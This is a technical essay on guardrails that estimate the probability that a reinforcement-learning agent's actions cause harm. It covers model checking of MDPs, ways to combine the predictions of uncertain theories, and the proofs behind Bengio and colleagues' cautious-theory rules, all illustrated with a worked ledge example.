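The one-step check detects the danger only once the agent is on the ledge, where crossing has a harm probability of 0.10. That is soon enough if the agent can wait there for a rope. But if the ledge is an icy slope on which the agent slides whatever it does, its last chance to avoid the risk was at Start, where the one-step sum was zero.

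Small risks also add up, so a limit on the risk of each step can still allow a high risk over a whole episode. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent in their bandit that took an action with a harm probability of 0.1 at each of its 25 steps would die in about 93% of episodes.

The MDP illustration in the paper covers only one step, but the harm probability can be any function of the theory, the context and the data. For a fixed horizon and policy, h_k is such a function, so the paper's general results also cover harm over several steps. The policy should be the one the agent will follow from now on, which may differ from the behaviour policy that generated the data. If a careful guide collected the data, a calculation based on the guide's habits will understate the risk to a reckless climber.

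### No limit on the number of steps

As k grows, h_k(s) rises towards a limit, h(s), which is the probability of ever entering a harmful state. One more step makes no difference to the limit, so h has to satisfy the recursion with the same function on both sides. It is 1 for harmful states and 0 for states from which the agent can never reach harm. Every other state contributes one linear equation. Writing x for Start and y for Ledge, theory B gives

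x = 0.2y

y = 0.1 + 0.9x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.02 + 0.18x, so x = 0.02/0.82, or about 0.0244. For any p, the same steps give x = p/(4 + p), which is about 0.0025 under theory A and 0.111 under theory C.

States that cannot lead to harm under the policy need to be given the value 0 before the equations are solved. Suppose the ledge also had an action "wait", which leaves the agent where it is, and the policy was to wait forever. The equation for Ledge would then be y = y, which any number satisfies, but the correct value is 0 because an agent that only waits never falls. A search through the possible transitions finds all the states that cannot lead to harm, and once their values are fixed at 0, the remaining equations have exactly one solution.

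An unlimited horizon suits tasks that end. Suppose the agent returned to Start for another trip each time it reached Goal. Under any theory with p above zero, the agent would then eventually fall, so theories A, B and C would all give a harm probability of 1. Jang and colleagues raise this objection to infinite-horizon safety probabilities in general, and instead measure how fast the probability of survival decays. With endless trips in the ledge world, that probability drops in the long run by about 1.7% per step under theory B and 0.17% under theory A. These rates distinguish the two theories, as would the harm probability over any fixed horizon that isn't too long.

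### When nobody has fixed the policy

Often nobody knows what the agent will do next. The calculation can then look for the policy with the least or the most harm, by replacing the average over actions with a minimum or a maximum:

h_k(s) = min (or max) over a of [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a, τ) × h_{k−1}(s')]

When "wait" is available on the ledge, the harm probability of "go" under theory B with an unlimited horizon depends on the agent's later behaviour. It ranges from 0, if the agent would always wait, to 0.0244, if it would always cross.

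The minimum is the right figure only if something will make the agent behave safely later. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a "shield", a guardrail that screens a learning agent's actions. The shield allows an action if the safest possible continuation keeps the risk over the next h steps at or below a threshold. By default, the threshold is 0.05 and h is 100, though the choice of h matters a good deal in some of the paper's test worlds. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose risk is close to that of the safest action, so the agent always has an allowed action, unlike the agent in the bandit experiments of Bengio and colleagues.

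The shield also screens later actions, so it helps bring about the safe continuation it assumes. But each check leaves out the risk that the agent has already taken, so the agent can take one acceptable risk after another, as in the bandit.

The maximum is the probability of reaching a harmful state if the agent acts as an opponent. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this use of MDPs in computer security, where the open choices represent an attacker's possible moves. The maximum is the safer figure for a guardrail that doesn't trust the agent, but it can be very restrictive, since many harmless actions leave the agent in a state from which it could do damage if it tried.

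The recursion chooses the best or worst action separately in each state, so neither calculation has to go through the policies one by one. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues explain in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that, for an unlimited horizon, it is enough to consider policies that always take the same action in the same state. A model with 100 states and two actions in each still has 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 10³⁰.

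Two other standard methods handle the unlimited horizon. Policy iteration starts with any policy, solves its linear equations, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing changes. Linear programming turns the whole problem into a set of inequalities. To find the maximum harm probability in the ledge world, it looks for the smallest x and y between 0 and 1 such that

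x ≥ 0.2y, y ≥ 0.1 + 0.9x and y ≥ y

Each action has one inequality, which requires a state's probability of harm to be at least as high as the probability of harm from taking that action there. The inequality for "wait" always holds, so it doesn't affect the solution, which is again 0.0244 and 0.122.

### What a model checker does

PRISM is one of several mature tools for these calculations. The user supplies a model and a property, both written in a formal language. The property might be the greatest probability of reaching Fall within four steps. PRISM lists the states and transitions, searches the graph for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, and computes the rest numerically.

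For MDPs, PRISM's default numerical method is value iteration, which applies the recursion above repeatedly. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) states that in a calculation from below, the k-th pass gives the probability of reaching the target within k steps. A guardrail with a fixed horizon of k steps therefore needs exactly k passes, and the result is exact apart from rounding.

With an unlimited horizon, value iteration needs a rule for when to stop. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the default is to stop when no value changes by more than one part in a million between passes, and to report an error if that hasn't happened after 10,000 passes. But a small change doesn't mean the estimate is close to the true probability. Suppose each step brings harm with probability one in ten million, ends the run safely with the same probability, and otherwise changes nothing. Harm and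 a safe ending are equally likely, so the true harm probability is 0.5. After one pass the estimate is 10⁻⁷, and a rule that stopped when the absolute change fell below 10⁻⁶ would stop there. PRISM's default uses the relative change, so value iteration would continue to the 10,000-pass limit and PRISM would report an error.

A less obvious example from Hartmanns and colleagues has two chains of states, one leading to the target and the other to a dead end. In each state the agent can either try to move one step along the chain, with an even chance of being sent back to the beginning, or jump straight to the target or the dead end with equal probability. The lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the target are 1/3 and 2/3. With chains of 20 states, ordinary value iteration in two model checkers returned 0.247 and 0.500.

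Both answers are too low. Value iteration normally starts from zero and increases toward the true probability, so stopping early gives an underestimate. For a guardrail, underestimating the probability of reaching a harmful state is the dangerous error. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that until about a decade ago, the standard version in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping.

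Interval iteration, which PRISM offers as an option, fixes this by running a second calculation downwards from 1, so that the true value lies between the two results. For "go" under theory B in the original four-state world, the bounds are 0.0236 and 0.056 after four passes, and 0.0244 and 0.0254 after eight. A guardrail can use the upper bound and stop iterating once that bound falls below the threshold.

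If the agent can stay in one place, the model has to be modified before the upper calculation. For example, if the agent can choose "wait" on the ledge and the calculation takes the maximum over actions, an initial value of 1 for Ledge never falls, because waiting always preserves it. To prevent this, model checkers merge any group of states in which the agent could remain forever into a single state and remove the actions that only keep it there.

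Policy iteration and linear programming give exact answers in theory, but rounding can make those answers wrong too. On the two-chain model, Hartmanns and colleagues found that every linear programming solver they tested with ordinary floating-point arithmetic failed once the chains were long enough, some at 19 states and the last at 35. Using exact fractions gave the right answer but took longer.

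### How the cost grows

One pass of value iteration takes one multiplication for every transition that has a positive probability. The four-state world has four such transitions. If each state has four actions and each action has three possible results, the work per pass grows in proportion to the number of states. Ten million states need 120 million multiplications per pass, which a modern computer can do easily.

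The number of transitions grows much faster if any state can follow any other. Ten million states with four actions would then have 4 × 10¹⁴ transitions. A Dirichlet prior with a positive count for every state produces this kind of model because it never gives a transition a probability of zero. Knowing which transitions are possible therefore saves computation as well as data. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and is uncertain only about their probabilities.

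Memory also limits how many states the model can have. PRISM's default engine stores two to four numbers for each state, and storing one number per state takes about 75 MB for ten million states. On a typical PC, PRISM can normally handle between 10⁷ and 10⁸ states. A state usually combines many separate facts, and each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so 27 such facts produce 134 million states, more than PRISM can normally handle.

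Symbolic methods go further by storing repeated patterns in the model only once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states. Engineers designed that protocol, and its model is very regular. A transition table learned from counts probably has far fewer repeated patterns, because nearly every row has slightly different numbers. PRISM's *Computation engines* recommends the non-symbolic "explicit" engine for models that amount to an unstructured list of states and transitions.

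For a fixed policy, the equations are linear and can be solved by Gaussian elimination, but PRISM uses repeated approximation because elimination doesn't scale well to large systems. For a policy that minimises or maximises harm, linear programming is guaranteed to run in time polynomial in the size of the model, while value iteration can need exponentially many passes. In practice, though, value iteration is usually faster. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* reports that linear programming often falls behind beyond a few thousand states, and *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes value iteration as often faster on common benchmarks.

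Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports that OpenAI has recently solved one of the big open problems in linear programming by finding an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. This improves the worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't by itself make linear programming faster than value iteration on ordinary models.

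Simulation avoids listing the states. The program generates many runs from the theory and counts how many end in harm, an approach known as statistical model checking. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that it works particularly well when the policy is fixed and the horizon finite. Smaller probabilities take more runs to estimate, so simulation is least useful for rare disasters. About 4,000 runs are enough to estimate a probability of 0.0244 with a standard error of 10% of its value, but a risk of one in a million would take about 100 million.

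A guardrail has to compute these probabilities for many theories, but it can do most of the work in advance. The recursion gives h_k for every state at once, and new data don't change what a fixed theory predicts. For theories A, B and C, a designer could compute three tables before the agent moves, and the guardrail would then only look up entries and update the posterior. This doesn't work if the learner keeps a single estimated model and revises it as the counts come in, because every revision requires a new table. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield only once every 1,000 episodes by default.

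### A one-step check in practice

A one-step check takes far less computation because it covers only the immediate results of a single action. Hau and Abate's cautious agent, described in the previous section, uses the one-step sum with yes-or-no labels. On the slippery grid, it must reach two targets in order without entering an unsafe cell.

The average number of violations during training, with the reported spread, was as follows.

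| Training episodes | Cautious agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.23 ± 1.47 | 8.14 ± 1.78 |
| 20 | 11.37 ± 1.81 | 14.26 ± 1.67 |
| 30 | 16.33 ± 1.53 | 19.34 ± 1.25 |
| 40 | 18.67 ± 2.57 | 21.51 ± 2.65 |

The rows appear to be running totals. If so, nearly all of the 13% reduction in violations after 40 episodes came between episodes 10 and 20, when the cautious agent committed about 3 violations and the ordinary agent about 6. Over the next twenty episodes, the two agents committed almost the same number, 7.30 and 7.25.

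It is puzzling that there was no further gain after episode 20. By then the ordinary agent may have learned to avoid the same moves without a check. Some of the remaining violations may also have come from places where every move was risky, which a one-step check detects only once the agent is there. A longer lookahead would help distinguish these explanations and would require very little computation on a grid of 100 cells, but Hau and Abate report results for one step only.

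The check didn't noticeably interfere with the task. After 40 episodes of training, the cautious agent completed it in 99.35% of tests.

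## How should the answers of many theories be combined?

After ten safe crossings, theories A, B and C still disagree about the next one, giving it harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50. The simplest way to get one number from them is the posterior predictive harm probability, which averages the theories' answers and weights each by its posterior:

P(H = 1 | x, D) = sum over τ of P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

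For the next crossing, this is 0.7212 × 0.01 + 0.2780 × 0.10 + 0.0008 × 0.50, or about 0.035, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 allows the crossing. Theory B contributes nearly four fifths of the total, although its posterior is only 0.28.

### Averaging models and averaging answers

Over a single step, the learner can take a shortcut. Instead of asking every theory for a harm probability, it can average the transition probabilities and ask the resulting model once. Writing out the one-step sum shows why this works:

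sum over τ of P(τ | D) × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a, τ) × P_harm(H = 1 | s')]

= sum over s' of [sum over τ of P(τ | D) × P(s' | s, a, τ)] × P_harm(H = 1 | s')

The bracketed term in the second line is the averaged model's probability of s'. The two sums can swap places because the harm label of s' is the same under every theory. If the label differed between theories, it would have to stay inside the average.

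The shortcut fails over several steps. Suppose p is either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability, so the averaged model has p = 0.1. Consider two plans. In the first, the climber makes ten crossings, and a single slip is fatal. In the second, the climber makes two crossings with a rope that catches one slip, so harm takes two slips in a row.

| Harmful event | Averaged model | Average of the theories' answers |
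|---|---|---|
| At least one slip in ten crossings | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 | ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.45 |
| Two slips in two crossings | 0.1² = 0.01 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 |

Both errors arise because every crossing shares the same value of p, while the averaged model treats each crossing as if it were on a new, randomly chosen ledge. A slip would prove that p is 0.2, so the probability of slipping again would be 0.2. A safe crossing makes p = 0 more likely than before, so the probability of a slip on the next crossing drops to 0.089. The averaged model gives 0.1 in both cases.

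The averaged model therefore overstates the risk when one slip is enough to cause harm and understates it when harm takes several. With two slips, the shortfall is exactly the variance of p, because the average of p² is the square of the mean (0.01) plus the variance (0.01). With three slips in a row, the averaged model gives 0.001, while the average of p³ is 0.004. This is worrying for systems with backups, where harm requires several failures. If the backups share an unknown weakness, the averaged model makes them look more reliable than they are.

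This matters more when a run comes back to the same unknown more often. In the original four-state world, few runs reach the ledge twice, so after ten safe crossings the two methods give almost the same risk for "go" with no step limit (0.0088 and 0.0087). For ten more crossings in a row, they give risks of 0.30 and 0.25.

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions under which the shortcut is exact for expected rewards, and the same algebra covers harm. The unknown probabilities for different states must be independent, and no run may visit a state twice. Adding a clock to the state meets the second condition by turning every revisit into a new state, so the paper calls that condition unrestrictive. But the clock breaks the first condition, because "Ledge at step 2" and "Ledge at step 4" still share the same p. Tying the parameters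 of two similar ledges also breaks independence, even if the agent crosses each ledge only once.

The reliable method is to run the several-step calculation separately for each theory and then average the results. *Inferential Induction* (2020) defines the "Bayesian value function" for rewards this way. With a Dirichlet belief there are infinitely many theories, so the learner draws perhaps a thousand transition models from the posterior and runs the calculation a thousand times instead of once. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method that takes less computation, which starts from the averaged model and adds correction terms that depend on the posterior's spread. For the ten crossings above, a second-order correction subtracts 0.19 from 0.65 and gives 0.46, close to the correct 0.45.

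### What an average hides

Even a correct average doesn't show how far the theories disagree. Suppose the committee imagined by Bengio and colleagues has ten members whose theories fit the data equally well. An action is harmless under nine of the theories and has a 0.4 probability of causing harm under the tenth. The average is 0.04, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 allows the action, even though it has a 40% chance of causing harm if the tenth theory is right.

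One theory can sometimes outweigh the majority. If the lone member had assigned a harm probability of 0.6, the average would have been 0.06 and the guardrail would have rejected the action, even though the other nine predicted no harm. When every other theory predicts no harm, a theory can force a rejection only if its posterior times its harm probability exceeds the threshold, so a theory with a posterior below 0.05 can't force one even if it predicts certain harm.

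Now compare an action to which all ten members assign a 0.04 probability of harm. The average is the same, but if a thousand people take this action, about 40 of them are harmed. If they take the disputed action, either none or about 400 are harmed. More data could also resolve the disagreement, whereas no amount of data would reduce a risk on which all the theories already agree.

The average still limits the danger, because the posterior probability that the true harm probability is at least t can't exceed the average divided by t. If the average is 0.04, there is at most a 10% chance that the true harm probability is 0.4 or more, which is exactly the committee's situation.

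Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail based on the posterior predictive harm probability in the exploding bandit, running 10,000 episodes at each threshold. The agent never died when the threshold was small. At larger thresholds it died often, and it generally earned less than an agent whose guardrail used the true theory. The guardrail that used the true theory also allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, where small risks add up over an episode, so averaging over theories doesn't explain all the deaths.

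### The mean and variance of the risk

One remedy is to report the spread of the theories' answers along with their average. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues treat the risk itself as uncertain. Their agent has a Dirichlet belief about each state-action pair. They define the risk of an action as the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps if the agent then takes the actions that look safest.

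They approximate this risk by a straight line around the posterior mean of the transition probabilities (a first-order Taylor expansion). The approximate mean is then the averaged model's risk, with the errors described above. The approximate variance depends on how sensitive the risk is to each transition probability and how uncertain that probability is. With one unknown probability p, this variance is the square of the line's slope times the variance of p.

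The agent combines the two numbers using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance. With confidence c, the risk is at most

mean + √(variance × c ÷ (1 − c))

After ten safe crossings from prior counts of (1, 1), p has a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.077. The bound at 95% confidence is 0.42, while the posterior's actual 95% quantile is 0.24. The bound is loose because it uses only the posterior's mean and standard deviation.

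It can also be wrong over several steps, because the mean and variance are approximate. In the example of the climber with the rope, the approximation gives a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the agent would be "at least 60% confident" that the risk is no more than 0.0345, but the risk is 0.04 with probability one half.

Mitta and colleagues prove that these problems disappear with enough data. The gap between the estimated and true risk, divided by the estimated standard deviation, approaches a standard normal distribution. The proof assumes that the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. This assumption is awkward for a safety method, because a guardrail is meant to stop the agent from repeatedly trying the dangerous pairs.

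Their main experiment is a slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid, where each move has a 4% chance of an unintended outcome. The agent looks two steps ahead and avoids actions whose bound exceeds a risk limit. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The required confidence falls as the agent revisits a state. The priors give the intended move a count of 1, 12 or 96 and every other outcome a count of 1. With five possible actions, the averages over ten agents were as follows.

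| Count for the intended move | Risk limit | Successful crossings | Entries into unsafe states | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 500 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 96 | 0.01 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 500 |
| 96 | 0.0033 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 500 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, with a penalty for unsafe states | none | 414.6 | 990.5 | 1,500 |

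The strict limit backfired with the uninformative prior. Near any unsafe state, every action looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. Some agents got stuck on one square until they slipped off it.

The prior with a count of 96 predicts slips correctly, but at the same limit it led to far more failures than the prior with a count of 12. The count-12 prior overstated the chance of slipping into danger from a neighbouring square (6.25% instead of 1%), so the agent kept further away. The experiment compares the method only with Q-learning, which has no guardrail, so it doesn't show how much the variance term helps beyond using the mean alone.

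### Quantiles and tail averages

With a sample of transition models from the posterior, the learner can skip the approximation and measure the spread of the models' harm probabilities directly. One option is to use the 95% quantile, which the true harm probability exceeds with at most 5% posterior probability. Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Wang and Zhou point out that CVaR equals the ordinary average when that fraction includes every case, and moves towards the worst case as the fraction shrinks.

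For the committee, the CVaR is 0.4 over the worst tenth of the posterior, 0.2 over the worst fifth and 0.04 over all of it. The quantile jumps from 0 at the 90% level to 0.4 just above it. It also does not depend on anything beyond the chosen level, so the 85% quantile would be 0 even if the lone member predicted certain death.

Han and colleagues explain why it helps to treat chance and ignorance separately. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. The policymaker could mix all the possible distributions together and look at the bottom 5% of the mixture, or find the bottom 5% under each distribution and concentrate on the distributions where they do worst. The two methods give different answers, and Han and colleagues think the second is fairer. When the harm is yes-or-no, mixing the distributions leaves only the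 posterior predictive harm probability, which doesn't show how much the committee disagrees.

Planning for the best quantile of the whole value is computationally difficult. Song and colleagues note that this quantile has no step-by-step recursion in general, and that finding the policy that optimizes it is NP-hard under general uncertainty. Song and colleagues, like Wang and Zhou, therefore apply the risk measure at every step, redrawing the unknown probabilities each time. This restores the recursion, but the resulting policy no longer optimizes a quantile of the whole value.

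Suppose a route crosses ten different ledges. Each ledge has a 5% chance of being dangerous, with p = 0.2, and is otherwise safe. The 90% quantile for each ledge is 0, so the step-by-step calculation gives a total risk of 0. But there is a 40% chance that at least one ledge is dangerous, and the 90% quantile for the whole route is 0.2.

Song and colleagues prove a correction for this, stated for rewards and independent Dirichlet beliefs. To be 90% sure of the total, the calculation must use roughly the 99% quantile at each state when there are ten states, and about the 99.99% quantile when there are 1,000. On the ten-ledge route, using the 99% quantile means treating every ledge as dangerous, which gives a risk of 0.89. That is cautious but far above 0.2.

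In both papers, the added pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed transitions, so halving it takes four times as much data. Both results require the steady visit shares mentioned earlier.

A guardrail can avoid much of the difficulty because it only has to evaluate a given policy, not search for the best one. It can compute the policy's risk under each sampled model, sort the results and read off the quantile. This takes one calculation per sample, and extreme quantiles need many samples, since a few hundred models give very little information about the worst one in a thousand.

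### The worst case over intervals

Interval methods do without a prior over theories. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard recipe. The learner counts how often each action led to each next state and puts a confidence interval around each transition probability. The recursion from the previous section then assumes the worst distribution the intervals allow:

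h_k(s) = max over allowed distributions of [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) × h_{k−1}(s')]

This takes little more computation than ordinary value iteration, because the worst distribution can be found separately for each state-action pair. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to more complex requirements about the order of events.

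After ten safe crossings, a standard 95% interval for p runs from 0 to 0.31. To be 95% confident in the whole model, the learner has to divide the permitted 5% error among all the intervals. Four states and two actions give 32 transitions, and splitting the error 32 ways raises the upper end to 0.51. Knowing which transitions are possible reduces the number of intervals. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) assumes that the learner knows this, and notes that other ways of computing the intervals may give tighter ones from the same data.

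If nobody has tried a state-action pair, the interval for the probability of each next state runs from 0 to 1. If one of those states is harmful, the worst case is certain harm, so the guardrail blocks the action. The interval represents ignorance accurately, but it can make an untried action look as dangerous as one known to cause harm.

The interval method also ignores connections between unknowns. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. How much each channel affects communication depends on the rover's location. Suppose data show that each channel works between 80% and 100% of the time, and data from a location that uses both equally show that they average 90%. If a safe journey needs each channel to work once, the interval method uses 80% for both and gives a failure risk of 0.36. But if one channel works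 80% of the time, the other must work 100%, so the risk can't exceed 0.20.

Schnitzer and colleagues use such connections to rule out impossible combinations, and report much tighter estimates than the standard intervals give. But the worst case can then no longer be found state by state, and finding the best policy becomes NP-hard in general, so they instead use simpler sets that are slightly too large.

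Bayesian versions of the method replace the confidence intervals with a region that holds most of the posterior probability. According to *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), these regions can be much less conservative when the prior is informative, but they take more computation. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when the target is a quantile, even carefully chosen regions can lead to a worse policy than necessary. A region containing 95% of the models is more than the task requires, because only one number, the total risk or reward, has to stay within bounds.

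A simpler alternative updates the two ends of each interval like posterior means. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), an end at u moves to (n × u + k) ÷ (n + N) after k falls in N crossings, where n is the prior strength. If the upper end starts at 1, ten safe crossings lower it to 0.09 when n is 1 but only to 0.5 when n is 10. These intervals tend to be tighter than confidence intervals, but they are not guaranteed to contain the true model.

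### The case for averaging

All this caution makes the methods slower to allow an action. For the ledge, the table shows how many safe crossings in a row each method needs before it allows the next one at a threshold of 0.05. The Bayesian methods start from prior counts of (1, 1).

| Estimate of p | Safe crossings needed |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 18 |
| 95% quantile of the posterior | 58 |
| Upper end of a 95% interval for p alone | 72 |
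| Cantelli bound at 95% confidence | 105 |
| Upper end of the interval, with the error split among 32 transitions | 140 |

Since the guardrail itself blocks these crossings, a stricter method may only move the danger to whoever collects the data.

Minimizing expected loss is another reason to use the average. Suppose that blocking an action incurs a loss of 1 and a fall incurs a loss of 20. If the posterior predictive harm probability is r, allowing the action has an expected loss of 20r, so the guardrail should block it exactly when r exceeds 1/20. Nothing else about the posterior affects the comparison. The committee's disputed action has an expected loss of 0.8 if allowed and 1 if blocked, so a guardrail that blocks it because of the lone dissenter increases the expected loss by 0.2. If the prior is right and the losses are known, no other rule has a lower expected loss for a single decision.

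I find this argument convincing as far as it goes, but it needs both conditions.

 

*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) reports that earlier work on planning with several weighted models either assumes that the weights are accurate or makes them all equal. Equal weights make the average depend on which theories someone happened to list. For example, adding another nine harmless theories to the committee would cut the disputed action's estimate from 0.04 to 0.021 without any new evidence.

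Another problem is that the calculation treats 400 injuries as exactly 400 times as bad as one, so it rates the action that reliably harms 40 people in a thousand and the disputed one that might harm 400 as equally bad. Someone who thinks 400 injuries together are more than 400 times as bad as one should give them more weight in the calculation, and then the spread of the theories' answers matters again.

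Wang and Zhou object to the opposite extreme, planning for a single worst case, because that case may be very unlikely. To avoid both problems, Bengio and colleagues' cautious guardrail takes the worst case among only the plausible theories.

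## What does choosing a cautious theory guarantee?

Bengio and colleagues give two rules for choosing a cautious theory. Both replace the posterior average with the harm probability under a single theory. The product rule picks the theory for which the posterior times the harm probability is largest. The plausible-set rule drops every theory whose posterior is too small, then picks the remaining theory with the highest harm probability.

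For each rule, the paper proves that the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. The proof for the product rule assumes independent data, and the bound holds only eventually. The proof for the plausible set works for any kind of data, and the bound holds at every step from the first, except with a small probability of failure.

### The product rule with independent draws

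The first proof assumes that transitions are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It also assumes that the list of theories is countable, has no duplicates and includes the true theory τ*, and that τ* has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior of τ* converges to 1 with probability 1. Bengio and colleagues take this result from a theorem J. L. Doob published in 1949.

Each draw changes the logarithm of the odds of τ* over a rival theory τ. The change is random, but its average is positive, and it equals the relative entropy between the two theories:

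sum over z of P(z | τ*) × ln[P(z | τ*) ÷ P(z | τ)]

If theory B is true on the ledge, each crossing adds an average of 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01) = 0.144 to the log odds of B over A, so multiplying those odds by 100 takes about 32 crossings. If A is true, each crossing adds an average of only 0.071 to the log odds of A over B, so multiplying those odds by 100 takes about 65 crossings. Only one random draw in six is a crossing, so this takes roughly 190 draws if B is true and 390 if A is true.

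The harm bound then takes two steps. Write h(τ) for the harm probability of the proposed action under τ, and τ̃ for the theory that the product rule picks. Once τ* has the largest posterior,

P(τ* | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because no theory has a larger posterior than τ*. The second holds because τ̃ has the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the estimate is at least the true harm probability. The argument uses only the ranking of the posteriors. Once τ* has the largest posterior and keeps it, the bound holds for every action and every definition of harm.

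The theorem guarantees that τ* eventually takes the lead for good, but when this happens depends on the data, and nobody can know that it has happened. If B is true, 25 safe crossings in a row have a probability of about 7%. After such a run, the product rule picks theory A and gives a harm probability of 0.01, a tenth of the true figure. More data would correct the mistake, but someone may already have relied on the estimate by then.

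### Why the true theory stays plausible

The second proof does not assume independence. It tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. W is large when the data make the true theory look implausible.

Suppose B is true and the three theories start with equal priors, so W starts at 3. A safe crossing raises the posterior of B to 0.377 and lowers W to 2.66. A fall lowers the posterior to 0.164 and raises W to 6.1. Under B, the expected value of W after the crossing is 0.9 × 2.66 + 0.1 × 6.1 = 3, the same as before.

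This works in general. Let m(z) be the probability of the next observation z, averaged over the theories with their current posteriors as weights. Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z) ÷ P(z | τ*). The expected new value under the true theory is therefore

sum over z of P(z | τ*) × W × m(z) ÷ P(z | τ*) = W × sum over z of m(z) ≤ W

The sum covers only observations that are possible under τ*. If other theories give some probability to observations that are impossible under τ*, the sum of m(z) is less than 1 and W falls on average. W is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its present value. All the probabilities are conditional on the record so far, so the argument covers rollouts and policies that change as the agent learns. A "go" does not change W, because the three theories agree about it.

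Ville's inequality, from 1939, bounds the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a given level. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price. Suppose you buy a share at price W₀ and sell it if the price ever reaches λ. If that happens with probability q, you receive at least qλ on average. If the share's price never rises in expectation, you can't receive more than W₀ on average, so q is at most W₀/λ.

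W starts at 1/P(τ*), so setting λ to 1/(δ × P(τ*)) makes W₀/λ equal to δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of one third, this lower bound is 1/60, or about 0.017.

A guardrail checks an action at every step, so it needs a guarantee that holds at all steps together. If a learner recomputed an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each crossing, one of those intervals would almost surely miss the true p eventually. Ville's inequality guarantees that in at least 95% of histories, the posterior stays above the floor at every step. In the others, it may stay below the floor for a long time.

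The posterior of the true theory may even stay near the floor forever, which is why Bengio and colleagues call the result tight. In their example, a rival theory gives a particular first observation probability 1, while the true theory gives it probability δ. After that, both theories treat every observation as a fair coin toss. If δ is 0.05 and the true theory's prior is 0.1, then with probability 0.05 the unlikely first observation occurs and the true theory's posterior drops to 0.0055, just above the floor of 0.005. No later observation distinguishes the theories, so the posterior never recovers. This cannot happen with independent draws, because the misleading event would have to keep happening.

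### Two bounds on harm

The floor gives a bound on harm almost immediately. The true harm probability equals P(τ* | D) × h(τ*) divided by P(τ* | D). The numerator is no larger than the largest such product over all theories, and the denominator is at least δ × P(τ*). So, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

h(τ*) ≤ [largest value of P(τ | D) × h(τ)] ÷ [δ × P(τ*)]

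Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound. Its denominator is usually so small that the bound exceeds 1, which every probability satisfies anyway.

The plausible set avoids the division. With theories ranked from highest posterior to lowest, a theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ × P(τ*), then τ* stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because, with that probability, the posterior of τ* is always at least δ × P(τ*), which is more than α, and the total that α multiplies can't exceed 1. While τ* is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least h(τ*). The idea of the set comes from earlier work on imitation learning by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, whose theorem the paper describes as essentially identical.

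The set is finite even if the list of theories is infinite. Each member's posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, so each member after the first multiplies that total by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. If α is 0.01 and the leading theory has a posterior of 0.72, the set can have at most 33 members. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

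### The rules on the ledge

After ten safe crossings, theories A, B and C have posteriors of 0.721, 0.278 and 0.0008. We set δ = 0.05, α = 0.01 and the threshold to 0.05. This α meets the condition because δ × P(τ*) is 0.0167 whichever theory is true.

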